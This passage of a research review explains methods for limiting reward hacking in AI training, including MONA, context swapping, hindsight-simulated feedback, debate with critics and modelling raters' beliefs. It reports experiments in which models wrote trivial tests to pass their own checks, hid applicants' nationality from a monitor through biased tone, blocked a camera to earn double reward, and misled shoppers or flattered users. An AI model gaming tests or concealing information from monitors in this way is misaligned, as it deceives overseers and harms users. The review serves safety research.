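$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big],$$

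while MONA favours the action that maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

An agent has a *control incentive* on a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. A theorem shows that when a MONA agent chooses $a_i$, it has control incentives on the immediate state and on the two rewards for that step, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has control incentives on all the states and rewards up to the end of the task. The proof follows from the causal influence diagram, since under MONA no path runs from $a_i$ through a later state to a reward that counts for $a_i$. But the MONA agent still has a control incentive on the approval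 $r^A_i$.

How well a MONA agent performs depends on the overseer's foresight. If the approval reward $r^A$ equals the future reward an optimal policy would earn, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the future reward a particular expert would earn, the agent does at least as well as that expert, so MONA can improve on imitating the expert.

Ordinary RLHF already resembles MONA when it rewards a chatbot for one reply at a time. MONA matters more for agents whose early actions can affect how someone judges their later ones.

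### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues built three tasks in which such an agent could cheat. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash read a short programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program that earned reward for passing those tests. The model was therefore setting the standard for its own later work. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. (The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve.)

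The researchers trained the model both ways, running each method ten times with the same rewards. Unlike MONA, ordinary training let the reward for the program influence how the model wrote its tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was often writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote a program that sorted the list, and it did better overall on tests it hadn't seen.

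The loan task tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. The model first summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and then used only the summary to accept or reject it. The researchers rigged the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the "right" decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A right decision scored +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

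The MONA model scored roughly 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher, although the monitor hardly ever caught it mentioning nationality. The data always favoured Welsh applicants, and the ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income". Swapping the nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary model's score but didn't affect the MONA model's.

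In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the model less likely to mention nationality openly. So the model could learn to hide what it was doing without a penalty from the monitor.

The camera task used a four-by-four board with two boxes and a hole. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and a camera would then detect it and end the episode. But an agent that first blocked the camera with a box could push both boxes in and earn double the reward. Agents trained with longer horizons were more likely to do this. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good results without cheating. MONA also corrected an agent that always cheated at the start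 of training, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed the contrast using the data released with the original work. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, made up of two simple classifiers that predicted how likely an action was to lead to intended behaviour or to cheating.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
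|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can barely push a box into a hole has little chance to cheat. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. With longer training, the agents might have become competent or learned to cheat.

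### When the overseer looks at the outcome

An overseer might prefer to see how an action turns out before rating it, rather than guess. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to favour the Welsh applicants. The agent was still myopic, but its reward for the current step now included the reward from the later decision.

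The researchers describe a range of ways to produce approval. At the safe end, the overseer asks whether the action would help them finish the task themselves, which rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. The researchers expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how much the action will help the agent finish the task. At the other end, the overseer waits until the task is finished and rates each action by the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

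Better predictions can also mislead the overseer. Suppose the overseer of the loan task consults a prediction market about how much reward a summary will earn. Traders who notice the biased tone will correctly predict a high reward, but they have no reason to explain why. The overseer then approves the summary without knowing about the biased tone.

### One step is enough to flatter

MONA doesn't remove the incentive to fool the overseer about the current action. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't solve sycophancy, because a chatbot can flatter someone in a single reply. Williams and colleagues showed, using simulated therapy users, that a model can learn to do a lot of harm within one or two exchanges. Asking the agent to justify its action may help the overseer, but it also gives the agent more opportunity to persuade.

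Short-sighted and long-horizon training can teach a model some of the same tricks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compares training on single replies with training on whole simulated conversations. In both cases, the reward model's scores kept rising while performance on a separate evaluation rose and then fell. Both kinds of training taught the model habits such as asking several questions at once or turning a question into a choice between options.

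Farquhar and colleagues answer that cheating within one step is often easier to detect, and they advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. This is practical when the step is a computer command, but harder when it is advice about a marriage, because even one paragraph may be more than anyone can judge without knowing the couple.

### What a short horizon costs

An agent trained this way will tend not to learn strategies whose point its overseer can't see, even brilliant ones. The researchers' example is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder until they saw how the game developed. An overseer rating moves in advance would probably have discouraged it. In Go, discouraging such moves would have no benefit, because the rules define winning perfectly. But when the reward is flawed,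 a baffling move may be a discovery or a trick, and the overseer may not be able to tell which.

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues saw MONA as preparation for much more capable systems. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, whose cheating they expected developers to notice and fix. The case for trying it sooner looks stronger now that Anthropic has trained an Opus-class model whose cheating ordinary alignment tests could easily miss. But a developer using MONA would have to stop rewarding an agent's early steps for the final result, such as a program that passes its tests, and that result is often the most reliable signal available.

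Removing the incentive also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A myopic agent may take the first step of a long trick because that step looks good by itself, and the remaining steps may then fall within its horizon. A longer horizon doesn't always improve performance, either. In one small decision problem that the researchers constructed, an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 and an agent looking two steps ahead earns −91.

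### Selection can restore the incentive

Even if each learner is short-sighted, the process that chooses between learners may not be. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that improve their scores by changing the people or data they will encounter later. The paper calls an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the learner doesn't act on it, and *revealed* if the learner would learn to act on it with enough capacity and training. A change to the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward stays the same.

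Their test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by 1. A myopic agent should therefore defect. In this test, the researchers want the agent to defect, because cooperating means giving up reward now to get better conditions later, much as an assistant does when it lowers a user's standards.

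Myopic agents trained in the ordinary way almost always passed. The researchers then added *population-based training*, also used in the recommender test of path-specific objectives, which regularly replaces the worst-scoring learners with copies of the best. The agents now often learned to cooperate, especially with large populations and frequent replacement. Individual agents' training didn't reward cooperation, but agents that had been cooperating had better conditions, so they tended to score higher when agents were selected for copying.

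Setting the discount factor to zero doesn't always make an agent behave myopically, even without any selection. The researchers ran Q-learning 30 times with this setting, so that only immediate rewards counted, and in 10 runs the agent settled on cooperating most of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly saw the results of cooperating after it had just cooperated and the results of defecting after it had just defected. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection. This happened only when the researchers gave the agent a particular starting history.

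Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so when one learner improves its environment, another gets the benefit. This reduced cooperation to nearly normal levels in most cases, though cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners. Context swapping also stopped the Q-learning failures.

Context swapping didn't work in a simulated news service, where seeing an article made users more interested in its topic and dull recommendations drove them away. Population-based training improved accuracy but also changed users' interests faster and further, and swapping made no significant difference to these changes. Krueger and colleagues think swapping was unsuitable because the copies of the service drifted apart, so a recommender that suited one no longer suited the next. Here too, the researchers had built the drift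 into the simulation.

### Is retraining such a loop?

Retraining a chatbot on its users' feedback doesn't automatically reward it for having changed them. If all users have become more generous raters, every answer's score rises equally, so training favors flattery no more than it did before.

The problem returns if users have different histories. Suppose half have had months of flattery and now rate any answer 0.9, while the rest have had frank answers and rate any answer 0.6. If the model remembers its users and keeps treating each group as before, flattery will average 0.9 in the data and frankness 0.6. Training on the pooled ratings will then favour flattery, although neither group prefers it. The Q-learning agent's data had much the same flaw. Asking each user to compare two answers would avoid this, because a generous user would rate both highly, but a thumbs-up applies to only one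 answer.

Choosing between versions of a model, as OpenAI did when it picked the HH version of GPT-4o, is closer to population-based training. A company that occasionally compares a few candidates selects much less strongly than an algorithm that compares them every few steps. A short trial may also end before anyone has changed. The selection pressure would grow if companies automated the comparison and ran it for months.

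Developers could try a form of context swapping, in which each user gets a different version of the assistant in each conversation. Suppose one version spends a conversation lowering a user's standards, as in the earlier example, and the user is then equally generous to every version. If each user has only one version, the standard-lowering version averages 0.83 and an honest one averages 0.60. If users alternate between the two, the honest version averages 0.87 and the other 0.76, because the honest version benefits from the lowered standards without spending a conversation lowering them.

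Unfortunately, alternating also spreads the harm from one version to the other. With the clickbait scores, when each reader sticks with one version, the version that serves good articles beats the clickbait version by 5.0 to 3.4. When readers alternate, clickbait ruins their trust in both versions, and the clickbait version wins by 3.8 to 2.3.

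## Does it help to ask people later, or to ask someone else?

A reader may rate a clickbait article highly when they open it and regret the rating a few minutes later. A developer could therefore wait until people know how good an answer was before asking them to rate it.

### Showing raters what happened next

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a training method on this idea. They point out that a rating at the end of a conversation is partly a forecast. A shopper who rates a sales chatbot before buying a television has to guess whether the television will suit them, and the chatbot's claims influence that guess. In their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, a language model simulates what the shopper buys and how it turns out, and the rater sees this before rating.

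Let $s$ be the state of the world, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution. Let $z$ be the shopper's state of mind after the conversation, $\theta$ their preferences, and $U$ the benefit they can expect from what they do next. The two kinds of feedback estimate

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z;\theta)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s,z;\theta)\big].$$

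The first average uses the shopper's beliefs, $b$, which the chatbot can change. The second uses the simulator's beliefs, $P$, which the chatbot can't change if the simulator never sees the conversation. The simulator may be wrong about televisions, but the chatbot can't raise its reward by making it more wrong.

In the main test, a chatbot knew the features of three products, and a simulated customer who needed a particular feature had to ask about it. The customer's true benefit was −1 for buying a product without that feature, 0 for buying nothing, and, for buying a product with it, the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. The table gives results for a small Llama 2 model trained with PPO.

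| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a much larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of a Llama 3 model, one trained on simulated immediate feedback and the other on simulated hindsight feedback. Right after the conversation, people rated the versions almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the immediate-feedback version and 3.69 for the hindsight version. Once buyers had learned whether the product met their needs, the averages were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rates were 64% and 23%. A company that compared the two versions by immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the hindsight version, which was the honest one.

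The method can also miss false claims. In one example, two dishwashers, priced at $950 and $770, had the adjustable racks a customer needed. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one had them. The customer bought it and got the racks, so nothing in the outcome revealed that they had spent $180 more than necessary.

### When waiting makes the rating worse

Both formulas use the same preferences $\theta$. If those preferences change while the developer waits, the later rating comes from a person the model has had longer to influence. Carroll and colleagues say that scoring everything by a person's final view gives a system "carte blanche" to influence that person.

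A little arithmetic shows which consideration wins. Suppose a misleading answer inflates the immediate rating by $m$. By the time of the later rating, events have corrected a fraction $f$ of that, but the person's altered standards have added $d$. The later rating is inflated by $(1-f)m + d$, so waiting helps only if

$$d < f\,m.$$

Take $m = 0.4$. The television arrives, the buyer sees the resolution, and nobody's standards have moved, so the inflation falls to zero. For Bob and his conspiracy theories, perhaps no event ever exposes the error. If his standards have shifted by 0.3, the inflation grows to 0.7. Alice, whose assistant soothed her worries about unhealthy food, is in between. If her health has corrected a quarter of the error and her standards have shifted by 0.2, the later rating is inflated by 0.5, which is slightly worse than asking at once. (As with good teaching, a shift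 in standards isn't always an error.)

Simulation has an advantage over waiting because it can show a rater a year's consequences in a few minutes, before a year of conversations has changed the rater's standards. But the simulator should report facts, such as Alice's blood pressure. If it reports how satisfied she ends up, the result will still depend on standards that the conversations have altered.

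Just asking people again later may not help much. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people consistently found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one and felt more inclined to follow its advice. But they rated each new conversation, not how earlier advice had turned out, so the trial doesn't test the kind of hindsight that matters for training.

### Someone who wasn't in the conversation

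In their 2021 paper on language agents, Kenton and colleagues suggested that a conversation should be evaluated by someone who did not take part in it. Users may resent being contradicted, while an outsider has less reason to. Such resentment could explain why the users studied by Naveed and Fain found the objective chatbot less respectful.

The table sets out what a change of judge does about the four routes to unearned approval.

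| Judge | False beliefs about the work | Changed standards | Skewed choice of what gets rated | Altered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, after seeing the outcome | Closed where the outcome exposes the error | Open | Open | Open |
| An outsider reading the transcript | Closed only if the outsider can check the facts | Mostly closed | Closed if the developer picks the transcripts | Open |
| A panel of outsiders | As above, with fewer individual slips | Mostly closed | As above | Open |
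| An AI judge with fixed weights | Closed only if the judge can check the facts | Closed for gradual change | Closed if it grades everything | Open |

To close the last route, developers have to store the score where the model can't reach it, whoever the judge is. The second route is only "mostly" closed for people because professional raters' tastes may drift too. An outsider who reads a persuasive answer can also be persuaded by it.

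Outsiders also know less about the user's situation, so they may miss mistakes the user would notice, such as a recommended train that doesn't stop at the user's station. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) makes a similar case about AI judges, comparing answers that a model revised using a person's feedback with answers it revised from the conversation alone. A sensible compromise might be to ask users what happened, such as whether the code ran, and ask outsiders how good the answer was.

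Adding more judges helps only with errors they don't share. Suppose three people judge independently. A misleading answer that fools each of them 30% of the time fools the majority 22% of the time, but one that fools each of them 60% of the time fools the majority 65% of the time. Training tends to find tricks that fool each judge more than half the time, because those earn the most reward.

Letting the judges talk to each other can make them less accurate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel and required them to agree, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of three that didn't have to agree, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Panels of different models showed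 the opposite pattern.

### AI judges and critics

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model acts as the judge, comparing answers using written principles, and its choices train the reward model. This judge doesn't come to favor the assistant over months of use, but its weaknesses also stay the same, so training has many chances to reward answers that exploit them. The judge that filtered harmful conversations out of user feedback missed many of them, and a penalty on agreement would depend on a similar judge.

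Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite model as judge. The judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only for measurement. As training went on, the reward rose, but the model became less accurate and the judge's verdicts became less reliable.

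They then added a critic. The same model learned both to solve problems and to attack solutions, and the critic received whatever share of the votes the solver lost, so the solver no longer gained from tricks the critic could expose. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. Accuracy then held up, which matters more than the two-point gain because a developer without an answer key can't see the peak and so can't stop training there.

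The critic can fool the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, apparently because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this, but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that unless developers restrict the players, debate training will probably teach them to fool the judge.

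### Do arguments help people catch mistakes?

Debate could also help human raters. In the main experiments by Carro and colleagues, people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. (They started below chance partly because the researchers had recruited about half of them for holding a mistaken belief about the topic.) Others questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, right or wrong, and their accuracy went from 51% to 49%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate improved people's accuracy on disputed claims about COVID-19, compared with a single adviser.

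A single adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time is an easy baseline to beat, since real assistants are usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that their AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on three questions in four. After talking to it, people were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answers. Reading arguments for both sides first did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but it helped when the AI was wrong. Those cases matter most for training, because approving an error teaches the model to repeat it.

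Weak judges seem particularly prone to approving wrong answers. In 14 of 20 settings examined in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), such approvals made up at least 70% of the AI judge's mistakes.

One could train only on verdicts that people feel sure about. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, people who had read a debate gave the right verdict 61% of the time. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy to 75%, but meant discarding almost three-quarters of them. But confidence isn't a safe filter when a model is trained on the verdicts that pass it. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched an AI's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

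Debaters can also exploit judges' ordinary biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one side of a debate used a technique such as verbosity to appeal to a known bias, and judges chose that side about 62% of the time. Judges who alluded to the bias in their explanations chose that side just as often (8 out of 13). The few who decided by looking for inconsistencies chose it only 2 times out of 8. That result is suggestive, but the sample is far too small to justify a training programme.

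### Reading a rating through the rater's beliefs

Developers could also keep the rating process the same and interpret the ratings differently. In an early RLHF experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. It learned to hover between the ball and the camera, and people watching the video approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose attributing the approval to what people believed they saw, which in this case was grasping.

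They assume that people value features of what happened. Let $\lambda_i$ be how far feature $i$ was really present, $\epsilon_i$ how far the rater believed it was, and $R_i$ how much they value it. Then

$$\text{rating} = \sum_i \epsilon_i R_i, \qquad \text{true value} = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i.$$

If developers know the beliefs, they can solve the first equation for the values and put them into the second. Suppose a user gives a score of 2 to a polite message admitting that a booking failed, and 10 to a polite message falsely claiming that it worked. Politeness is then worth 2 and a booking 8. The user who got the false message received only politeness, so the message's corrected score is 2, the same as the honest one's. The model no longer gains by lying, but it gains by being honest only if honesty is on the list of features.

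The calculation fails if the ratings don't separate the features. If a user has only rated polite messages about apparent successes, we can infer that politeness and a booking are together worth 10, but the booking could account for all of that value or none of it. Lang and Forré show that this ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs cover enough different combinations of features.

Nobody can list everything a real rater believes. The researchers prove that a looser model of those beliefs is enough if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large language model, but haven't tried it. The method also treats the values $R_i$ as fixed, so it corrects for a deceived rater but not for one whose standards have been changed by the AI being trained.

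### Where a program can do the judging

When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can train a model without human approval. The model can't persuade the program to accept a wrong answer, though it may still find ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. But the reward covers only what the program checks, so rewarding a correct final answer doesn't make the model's explanation honest.

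Kenton and colleagues say that tasks without an answer key include summarising long documents, open-ended research and value judgements. Advice is hard to check because someone who takes a new job never finds out how staying would have gone. A test of tone has to include people's reactions, because they are much of what the developer wants to measure. When people disagree about values, they also disagree about what a correct answer would be. A program can check the drug dose in a reply to a grieving user, but a person, or a model trained on people's judgements, still has to decide whether the rest was kind or merely flattering.
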